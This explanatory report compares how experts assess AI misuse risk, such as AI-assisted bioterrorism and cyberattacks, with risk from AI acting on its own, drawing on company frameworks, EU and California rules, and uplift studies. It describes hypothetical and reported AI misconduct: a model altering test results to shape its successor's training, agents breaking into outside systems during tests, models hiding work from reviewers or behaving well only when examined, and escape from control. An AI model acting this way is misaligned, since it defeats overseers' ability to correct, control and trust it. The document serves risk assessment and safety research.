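# How far expert risk assessments reach: misuse of AI by people and AI acting on its own

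## Two kinds of AI risk and the people who assess them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can contribute to serious harm in at least two ways. A person can use it as a tool, for example to help make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Or a system that works with little supervision can take harmful actions that nobody told it to take. Governments, AI companies and outside researchers try to estimate how likely each of these is and how bad it would be. They rely for much of this on specialists in a single field, such as biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens), cybersecurity or nuclear policy. Those fields developed largely around human attackers and human decisions. Many specialists therefore assess how an attacker might use AI, but not what AI might do without one.

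Most of the discussion concerns general-purpose AI models, which developers train on broad collections of data and which can write, program, answer scientific questions and do much else. People in the field call the most capable ones frontier models. With access to tools such as a web browser, a model can work as an agent, carrying out a task of many steps with little human input. Most of the trouble with definitions starts because an agent can do the harmful steps itself, no matter who wanted them done.

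### What a risk assessment contains

A risk assessment needs a scenario, a probability, a severity and a time span. An invented example is "There is a 2 percent chance that by the end of 2030 a terrorist group, with help from AI, releases a pathogen that kills more than 10,000 people." The scenario is a terrorist group releasing a pathogen with help from AI, the probability is 2 percent, the severity is more than 10,000 deaths, and the time span runs to the end of 2030. Without the time span, the probability means very little, since a risk of 2 percent a year adds up to about 18 percent over a decade.

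Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks the scenario down further into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For chemical and biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of the weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The split is useful because a model can have these capabilities without causing harm. The same knowledge of biology serves medical research, so an assessor has to show how it would lead to the release of a weapon.

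The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these elements into commitments for AI companies. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups for its chapter on safety and security. A company that signs the code must write scenarios for each risk it identifies and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimates can be numbers, labels such as "moderate", or positions in a grid of likelihood against impact. Labels are easier to agree on than percentages but much harder to compare or add up.

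Severity is another source of confusion because "catastrophe" has no fixed size. Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent may mean entirely different events. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Chin gives several million deaths as an example, which is more than ten thousand times the number of people in California's threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary safety framework, reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems.

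Where do the probabilities come from? For car accidents an analyst can count past cases. Nobody can do that for an AI-assisted pandemic, so assessors often turn to expert elicitation: a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts and combining them. In a typical version the organizers write a precise question, ask each expert separately for a probability and for reasons, show the group its own spread of answers, let people revise, and then combine the results. The way of combining matters more than one might expect. If five experts answer 1, 2, 2, 5 and 20 percent, the median is 2 percent and the average is 6. (AI developers also use "elicitation" for something else, namely getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do. The code uses the word in that sense.)

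A figure that one researcher gives a reporter is not an elicitation in this sense. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, but the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* also quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A structured procedure improves on this by showing the experts' reasons and disagreements, but the resulting estimate still covers only the question they were asked. If virologists are asked about terrorists and pathogens, their estimate does not cover other AI risks.

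### Four questions that separate the two kinds

Misuse risk is the risk that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Autonomous AI risk is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm through actions that no person directed it to take. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who chooses the goal, who carries out the steps, who, if anyone, intends the harm, and what would stop it.

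In 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800 (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023). If a similar group tried again with an AI system to correct its chemistry, its members would still be the ones who chose the goal, bought and mixed the ingredients, and intended to kill. The police could still arrest them, and chemical suppliers could still refuse to sell to them. The AI's developer could also train the model to refuse such requests and close the group's account.

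For autonomous AI risk, picture a model that writes code inside an AI company, including code that the company will use to train the next model. Nobody asks it to interfere. It nonetheless alters some test results, so that its successor keeps a tendency the developers meant to remove. Anthropic considers settings like this one the likeliest place for such a risk in the near term, because models in heavy use at AI companies could affect both the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. No person chose this goal or meant any harm. Arresting somebody would accomplish nothing. The protection would have to come from code review, limits on what the model can reach, monitoring, and evidence about how the model tends to behave. ("Goal" here is shorthand for the outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about. The definition does not depend on whether a machine can want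 anything.)

Company procedure already reflects this difference in protections. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates misuse from a second group of risks, which covers misalignment and the use of AI to speed up AI research. When a model reaches a dangerous capability level for misuse, Google checks the adequacy of its deployment safeguards only before releasing the model outside the company, where the attackers are. For the second group, it also checks before high-risk uses inside the company. In assessing misuse, Google considers how often related events have happened, while for the second group it considers the model's propensities. At the lower of its two warning levels for the second group, it can accept the risk because the model very probably lacks harmful propensities. That argument doesn't work for misuse, because a terrorist could use a model that simply follows instructions.

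Even the vocabulary of security work reflects a focus on human attackers. Cybersecurity professionals call mapping the ways an attack could unfold "threat modeling." Chin prefers "risk modeling" for AI because the older term implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

People often use two other terms, misalignment and loss of control, for autonomous AI risk, though neither means quite the same thing. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It is a property of a system, and many instances are trivial. For example, a model that pads its answers because human raters rewarded length is misaligned but not dangerous. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, stop or constrain an AI system. It comes in degrees, and *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of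 Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes concerns ranging from present-day risks to existential ones. An agent that did a great deal of damage in one afternoon, then shut down as soon as someone told it to, would cause autonomous harm with little or no loss of control.

### Cases on the border

The four questions give matching answers in the clean examples and conflicting ones in several cases that people actually worry about.

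| Case | Who chooses the goal | Who carries out the steps | Where the intent to harm lies | What would stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group makes nerve gas with an AI system's advice | The group | The group | The group | Refusals, closed accounts, controls on chemicals, police |
| A model tampers with its successor's training | No person | The AI system | No person | Code review, restricted access, monitoring |
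| An agent does harm on the way to a harmless goal | A person sets the task; the system selects the harmful means | The AI system | No person | Limits on what the agent can reach, monitoring |
| A person releases a harmful agent | A person, at the start | The AI system | That person | Before release, the usual checks on misuse; afterwards, containment of the agent |
| An AI system acting alone uses a pathogen or a cyberattack | No person | The AI system, perhaps through people it pays or deceives | No person | Controls on the AI system, plus ordinary defenses against pathogens and hacking |

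When an AI system causes harm while doing a harmless task, it is less clear who chose the goal. This is what people usually mean by an agent "going rogue", which ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes as acting beyond the task that someone gave it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Testers had set the tasks, so in one sense people chose the goal, and some observers pointed out that people had also switched off some of the safeguards. But carelessly switching off safeguards is different from telling a model to break in. If nobody directed the break-ins, they belong under autonomous AI risk, and the missing safeguards help to explain why nothing stopped them.

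When someone deliberately releases a harmful AI agent, a person intends the harm but the agent carries it out. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this as malicious use, which seems right because the person meant the harm and set it going. But the agent might still be running after the police have arrested that person. An expert on terrorism could help estimate how many people would want to release such an agent, but judging whether anyone could contain it afterwards requires knowledge of AI systems. If the agent went on to do damage that its releaser never had in mind, some of the harm would be autonomous even by a strict definition.

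For specialists, the most important of the three cases is an AI system that acts alone and uses a biological or cyber weapon. Axios lists both weapons among the means that a rogue system could, in theory, use. The answers about goal, steps and intent all point to autonomous AI risk, but the answer about what would stop the harm is less clear. Much of what a biosecurity specialist knows still applies, such as how hard it is to grow a virus, how fast it spreads and how long a vaccine takes. The specialist's knowledge of the first part of the scenario does not apply, because the record of past terrorist groups gives no guidance on whether an AI system would attempt such an attack or how it would get the laboratory work done.

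A specialist can limit a risk assessment to their own field or to misuse by people, and these limits exclude different risks. A biosecurity expert who considers only human attackers leaves out a biological attack by an AI acting on its own, even though that risk falls within their field.

Anthropic's category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings includes both kinds of risk. It covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage if directed toward it "either deliberately or inadvertently". That would include a model that an employee secretly trained to sabotage its users, as well as one that picked up the tendency by accident. The category mixes different causes, but it makes sense for preventing sabotage because many of the same checks would catch both.

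The two-way split omits a third group of risks. This group consists of accidents in which neither a person nor an AI pursues a harmful goal, such as bad medical advice from an unreliable model, and slow social harms, such as lost jobs or a gradual loss of human autonomy.

### How official lists divide the ground

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies may use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, signatories always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN, for short); cyber offence; harmful manipulation, meaning the distortion of people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale; and loss of control. The definitions of all but the last begin with "enabling". They concern what a model makes possible for somebody, and for weapons and cyberattacks the code expressly mentions lower barriers for malicious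 actors. Loss of control has a different grammar. It covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the code names misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible origins. Counting headings, then, the code has three for misuse and one for autonomous AI risk. (The count is a poor guide to importance. One heading can hold the largest risk on the list.)

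SB 53 divides the risks differently. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Help with a weapon is misuse and evasion is autonomous, but the unsupervised crimes could be either, because the test is oversight, not intent. An agent that extorts people meets that test whether a criminal set it to the task and walked away or it began unasked. On a plain reading, a hacker who steers an AI system closely through every stage of an attack appears to fall outside the definition, although the legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking as a danger.

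The companies have to fit their frameworks to these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the four headings of the EU code, uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and puts California's autonomous crimes under loss of control. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google lists CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation as forms of misuse. Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers helping well-funded teams make new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic also has a threshold for misaligned AI and one for automated research.

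Automated research fits neither kind of risk well. Speeding up AI development doesn't itself harm anyone, but Google says it could worsen misalignment, misuse and wider social risks by reducing society's ability to manage them. An assessor who has only these two categories will tend to put it under autonomous AI risk, as the company frameworks mostly do.

The overlap between these lists is weaker evidence of agreement among independent experts than it may seem, because the lists influenced one another. Company frameworks came first and served as a foundation for regulation in both California and the EU, as the research organization GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the companies have since rewritten some of their frameworks to match the regulation. Not every list divides the risks in the same way, either. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reviews the science for policymakers,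 uses three categories, and according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* it places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. That placement may well lead readers to picture a breakdown, but most people who study loss of control worry about a system that pursues the wrong goal very effectively.

### Who assesses what

Under the EU code, teams that test a model for a given risk must combine technical skill with knowledge of that risk. A relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field counts as a qualification. If the field is too young for that, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a neighboring field also counts. This allowance matters most for loss of control, which has no profession comparable to the long-established ones in virology and network security.

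Specialists in biosecurity and chemical weapons do most of the work of assessing biological and chemical risks. They design the tests and judge whether a model's answers would actually help someone in a laboratory. Security professionals do the same for cyberattacks. Nuclear risk is harder for companies to assess. OpenAI points out that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and it plans to work with national security officials. OpenAI's work on assessing harmful manipulation is still at an early stage, and the company expects to rely more on watching how people use a model after release than on testing it beforehand.

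Most of the people who assess autonomous AI risk are AI researchers, and many of them work for the developers. This is partly because developers have information that outsiders would struggle to obtain. Google, for example, may use information about its own internal progress to judge how far its models speed up AI research. The methods are also less settled. OpenAI calls its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, but does not describe its tiers for weapons and cyberattacks that way. Written rules cover outside review for every category of risk. The EU code generally requires independent evaluators with significant expertise in the risk they assess, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties. Neither requires experts on one kind of risk, such as virologists or AI researchers, to have a view on the other.

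If a panel of biosecurity specialists produces the 2 percent estimate from the invented example, and the estimate is good, it covers terrorists who use AI to release a deadly pathogen before the end of 2030. It does not cover cyberattacks, which another panel would assess, loss of control that does not involve disease, or even a pathogen released by an AI system without terrorists, though that is also a matter of biology. A reader cannot tell from the number alone whether the panel thought these other scenarios negligible, felt unqualified to judge them, or was never asked about them, and a newspaper may well report the 2 percent as "the risk from AI". When a specialist assesses AI risk only within one field, what does the result cover, and what does it leave out?

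## How specialists assess a misuse risk in their own field

The panel in the invented example would probably have reached its 2 percent in steps, because people have poor intuitions about events this rare. The usual method is to break an attack into parts that somebody knows something about, estimate a number for each part and multiply the numbers.

### From an attacker to a yearly risk

The assessor first chooses a type of attacker. A state weapons program and a lone graduate student differ so much in money, skill and patience that AI would help them in different ways, so a single risk estimate can't describe both. The assessor then splits the path from intention to harm into stages, such as getting equipment, doing the technical work, avoiding the police and causing the intended damage. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a skeptical review, recommends studying this whole chain instead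 of only testing what AI models can do in biology, because an attacker would also need materials, practical skill and a laboratory.

For each stage, the assessor first estimates a baseline, which is the chance of success without the AI capability under study, and then the uplift, which is how much the capability would add to that chance. Uplift is hard to interpret without the baseline, because ten extra percentage points make success eleven times as likely if the baseline is 1 percent but only a fifth more likely if it is 50 percent.

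When specialists multiply the chances of success at each stage, the number for each stage should be the chance for someone who has already got through the earlier ones. Suppose that one would-be attacker in ten can do the technical work and one in five can avoid the police. If the two abilities are unrelated, one attacker in 50 has both. But people who can do difficult technical work are probably more careful than average, and if half of them can avoid the police, one attacker in 20 has both.

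To get a yearly risk, the assessor also multiplies by the number of people who might attack and the share of them who would try in a given year. Multiplying that risk by the deaths from a successful attack gives expected deaths per year. This is an average over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no attack.

Since nobody knows the exact value of any factor, a careful assessor gives a range for each. A computer then picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The spread of the results, which is usually very wide, shows how uncertain the final number is.

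### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, applied this method to "lone wolves", which he defined as one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organization. He considered the risk that they cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He left out state programs and anthrax, among other threats, and suggested treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

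He multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the education and money to make an attempt
- the share who could make a virus in a working laboratory
- the share of those who could also manage everything outside the laboratory
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimated the number of people mostly from data, scaling US statistics on degrees and household wealth up to the world. For the number of deaths, he drew on research into natural pandemics and chose a central value of 2.5 million.

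Righetti relied more on experts to estimate the chance of success in the laboratory, but they disagreed. An earlier panel of twelve had given highly skilled people a 55 to 75 percent chance. A later survey implied about 11 percent for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, after allowing for how soon most attackers would give up. Righetti settled on 20 percent. He estimated how soon attackers would give up from how long past plotters had spent preparing, and used data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships as a rough check. He concluded that about half of the attackers drop out with each doubling of the time required, so about 8 percent of those who put in one month would last a year.

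Past cases are more useful for estimating the factors that resemble ordinary terrorism. In one database, terrorists obtained a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in 263 of 581 attempts. Righetti compared this record with several others to estimate the chance of success outside the laboratory, then raised his figure because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would be unusually capable.

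The share who would try was harder to estimate. Righetti considered past cases of people who might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could, which suggested about one attempt a year per 100 million science graduates. Attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested a rate ten times as high, and he chose a value between the two. He treated the much higher figures from survey respondents as an upper limit, and some were so high that he suspected those respondents had misread the question. He put the chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic at 20 percent, which is largely his own judgment because he found no public estimate.

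Righetti then imagined future AI systems that would enable an additional 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory, and would help people write attack plans that a panel of judges found satisfactory. The table shows his central values without and with such systems. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | Everyone else with the means |
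|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also manage the rest | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 4.4% | 0.07% → 1.3% |

(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share "caught or stopped", but his text and arithmetic treat it as the share who succeed.)

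Adding up the last row gives a yearly attack risk of about 0.9 percent without the AI systems and 6.9 percent with them. One attack in five would become an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.17 to 1.4 percent. Righetti's published figures, 0.15 and 1.0 percent, differ a little because they come from a simulation over the full ranges. He estimates that the AI systems would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which is OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

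Most of the increase comes from the science graduates. People with doctorates account for about 70 percent of the attack risk in the table without AI, but science graduates account for more than 60 percent with it. AI improves the graduates' ability to make a virus. Righetti also doubles his estimate of how often they try, since several experts had pointed out to him that people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work.

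Righetti's estimates are highly uncertain. His 90 percent range runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent a year without the AI systems and from 0.15 to 13 percent with them, so the two ranges overlap. Six specialists and five superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range predictions) reviewed his work and gave their own estimates. Their median rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

The sevenfold increase depends on fewer estimates than either percentage does. The death toll and the chance that a virus spreads are the same with and without AI, so they cancel out of the ratio, and Righetti could be wrong about both without changing it. The ratio does depend on how often science graduates would try. If they almost never would, the increase would be closer to twofold, because AI only doubles the chance that people with doctorates succeed.

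### What a larger panel expected

Righetti drew on a survey by Williams and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That threshold is ten times Righetti's, and the question was not limited to lone attackers. Most of the specialists had a doctorate, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

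The median specialist put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, but expected it to rise to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus.

They thought safeguards could undo most of this increase. They considered a combination in which AI companies keep their models private and hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and governments require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. With both in place, their estimate fell from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the superforecasters' results on the rise in risk were similar. This supports the specialists' numbers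 only modestly, because two groups with different training could still share the same mistaken picture of what AI can do. Righetti's results also look much like theirs, as expected, since he used their answers.

Both groups were wrong about timing. Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3, a model available in April 2025, already matched them.

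Respondents who expected AI to reach this test score in the 2030s may have pictured an AI that could coach a beginner through real laboratory work. Doing well on a written test doesn't show that a model can do that, so we can't conclude that the yearly risk was 1.5 percent in 2025.

### A test with real beginners

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone and without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory, on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without their usual safety filters. The staff who assessed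 the samples did not know which group had produced them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

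The trial's results are consistent with a small benefit from AI, but not a very large one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

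AI helps beginners much more with work done on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. An assessor who assumed the same uplift for a laboratory stage would probably overestimate the risk.

The trial also provided a rare chance to check forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists predicted the trial's result before learning it.

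| | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity specialists fell between the other two groups. The virologists did worst, mostly because they overestimated beginners rather than AI. The gap between their two medians is ten percentage points, not much larger than the superforecasters' eight. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

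Respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's result best started lower, at 0.18 percent, and ended at 0.10 percent.

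The change may be so small partly because beginners with chatbots are only part of this risk. The definition of the outbreak also included laboratory accidents, and some attackers already have the skills. Responses to a hypothetical question fit this explanation. When respondents imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk only about doubled, to 0.7 percent.

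### The same method for cyberattacks

Cybersecurity specialists have many more past attacks to study than biosecurity specialists do. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, contrasts a "huge sample size" of cyberattacks with fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. The larger record should make baselines easier to estimate, but it helps less with estimating uplift because most of the attacks happened before attackers widely used AI.

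In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. They took baselines for these factors from past incidents and had a specialist review them. To estimate how much AI would help attackers, they ranked hacking exercises by difficulty and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve exercises up to a given level.

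The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment. Even that one scenario required up to 50 estimates from each person. For each estimate, the specialists gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), recommends asking for these four items to reduce overconfidence.

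Some answers were still odd. One specialist's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI made them much worse at their work. Murray and colleagues suspect that this person ignored the baseline. Another specialist gave the same estimate for the easiest and hardest exercises.

The researchers also checked whether each specialist gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation was 0.8 for one specialist and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. A narrow range may therefore mean different things from different specialists, though the correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong. Specialists also disagreed far more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which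 cannot exceed 100 percent.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five different specialists, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare simulated specialists with human ones, the simulated specialists gave estimates up to 70 percent lower for the open-ended quantities. They also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI than from a less capable one. Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given that eight scenarios rest on simulated specialists.

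### Why biosecurity specialists disagree

Specialists who accept the staged method can still reach very different results because they assign different numbers to the same stages. They have long disagreed, for example, about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a known virus outside their own specialty, while others thought that most beginners could do it with online courses.

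Those who consider skill a high barrier point out that new students often need months to carry out a procedure, even with supervision. Their critics reply that many of the standard examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, before the methods became simpler. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risks, suggested to the publication Transformer that some of the knowledge involved may only seem tacit because no person can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, whereas an AI model can. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also of SecureBio, and their co-authors go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defense.

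Active Site's trial partly supports each side. The low completion rate suggests that the work as a whole is hard for beginners. But more than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

Bad advice from the AI models was also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often been wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. That may not be enough to get a beginner through the whole process, but the 2025 result is a poor guide to what beginners could do with the models available in late 2026.

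The other big dispute is about which attackers matter. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about beginners. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*). A trial with beginners provides little evidence about people like these. On Righetti's numbers, skilled attackers account for most of the risk at present, and beginners would pose the greater risk only if AI gave far more of them the necessary skill. So the two camps may disagree less about today's attackers than about how quickly AI will improve.

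Determining how many people want to cause an epidemic is even harder. Batalis points out that having the skill "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and medicine, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Terrorists who want attention for a cause have weapons that are easier to use, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters.

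However, some extremists do want to kill as many people as possible, and public records may miss plots that failed early. For ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person, Righetti counted about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. If they are right, the public record undercounts the threat by a factor of at least 30, and a baseline for other weapons could be off by as much.

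### A human attacker in every stage

These specialists disagree with one another, but they all assume the attacker is a person who uses AI as a tool. Righetti counts people with degrees and savings, and estimates how many will give up after three months, how many will make a mistake that alerts the police, and how few want to kill strangers at all. Murray and colleagues count criminals and the attempts each makes in a year. Active Site tested whether AI could make up for a beginner's lack of skill with laboratory equipment. These are sensible things to measure for that kind of attacker.

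If an AI system acted on its own, the last two of Righetti's factors, which cover what happens after a release, could stay the same, but the first four would have to change. An AI system has no degree or savings, and nobody knows whether it would lose interest the way a dieter does. Developers have started to measure how much laboratory work a model can direct. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest model could carry out by itself. A test like this could eventually provide a number for success in the laboratory, but not for the yearly rate of attempts, which Righetti based on terrorists and assassins.

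## How the risk from AI acting on its own is assessed

To assess the risk from AI acting on its own, an assessor has to judge an AI system and its setting rather than a human attacker. The assessor estimates the system's capability (whether it could do the harm), propensity (whether it would try) and opportunity (whether its setting would let it succeed).

In principle, these estimates can be multiplied, like those for the stages of a bioterrorist attack. For example, an assessor might give a 50 percent chance that next year's best model has the skill to tamper with the training of its successor, a 2 percent chance that a model with that skill would try, and a 20 percent chance that the company's checks would fail to stop it. The risk is then 0.2 percent. Again, each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. A model skilled enough to tamper with training is probably also good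 at hiding its work from reviewers, so a company that tests its checks on weaker models will overestimate how well they work.

### Evidence on capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability has the most evidence because testers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks weren't hard enough to show the limits of the model's ability.

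Such tests generally have this weakness. One success proves that a model has a skill, but to show that it lacks one, testers need tasks that it fails despite making its best effort, and they are running short of those. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

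Specialists can interpret much of the evidence on capability, as they already do for misuse. Identifying which skills would let a system escape human control is harder. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organization Apollo Research, found no consensus on which capabilities escape would require, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous.

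Evidence on propensity is more indirect. Researchers read transcripts of what models did in tests and in real use, look for tendencies that a particular training method might have produced, and compare new models with older ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer puts such evidence together. The company asks whether its models could have a severe harmful tendency that runs through most of their behavior and that it has failed to notice. It offers four reasons for doubting this:

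- its experience with earlier models (which makes the problem "unlikely")
- its experience with training processes that it designed adversarially ("somewhat unlikely")
- the specific training of the current models ("somewhat unlikely")
- its tests of how the current models behave ("unlikely")

It concludes from these reasons that the problem is "very unlikely". Several moderate reasons can together support a strong conclusion if they could fail independently, but these may fail together. If models behave well whenever they are being examined, both the record of earlier models and the tests of the current ones could mislead the company in the same way.

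Judging this evidence requires knowing how training shapes a model's behavior, which is outside a virologist's expertise. AI researchers know more about this, but nobody has a long record of predicting what models will do on their own.

Opportunity is the part that established specialists are best placed to assess. Stix and colleagues divide it into the deployment context (what people use the system for and where), the system's affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with those means without asking). The same model can pose very different risks when it drafts emails for a shop and when it runs part of a power grid. Grid operators know better than AI researchers what would happen if someone opened the wrong switch. Security engineers already know how to check what a program can access, and their principle of "least privilege", giving a program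 only the access its task requires, applies to AI agents too.

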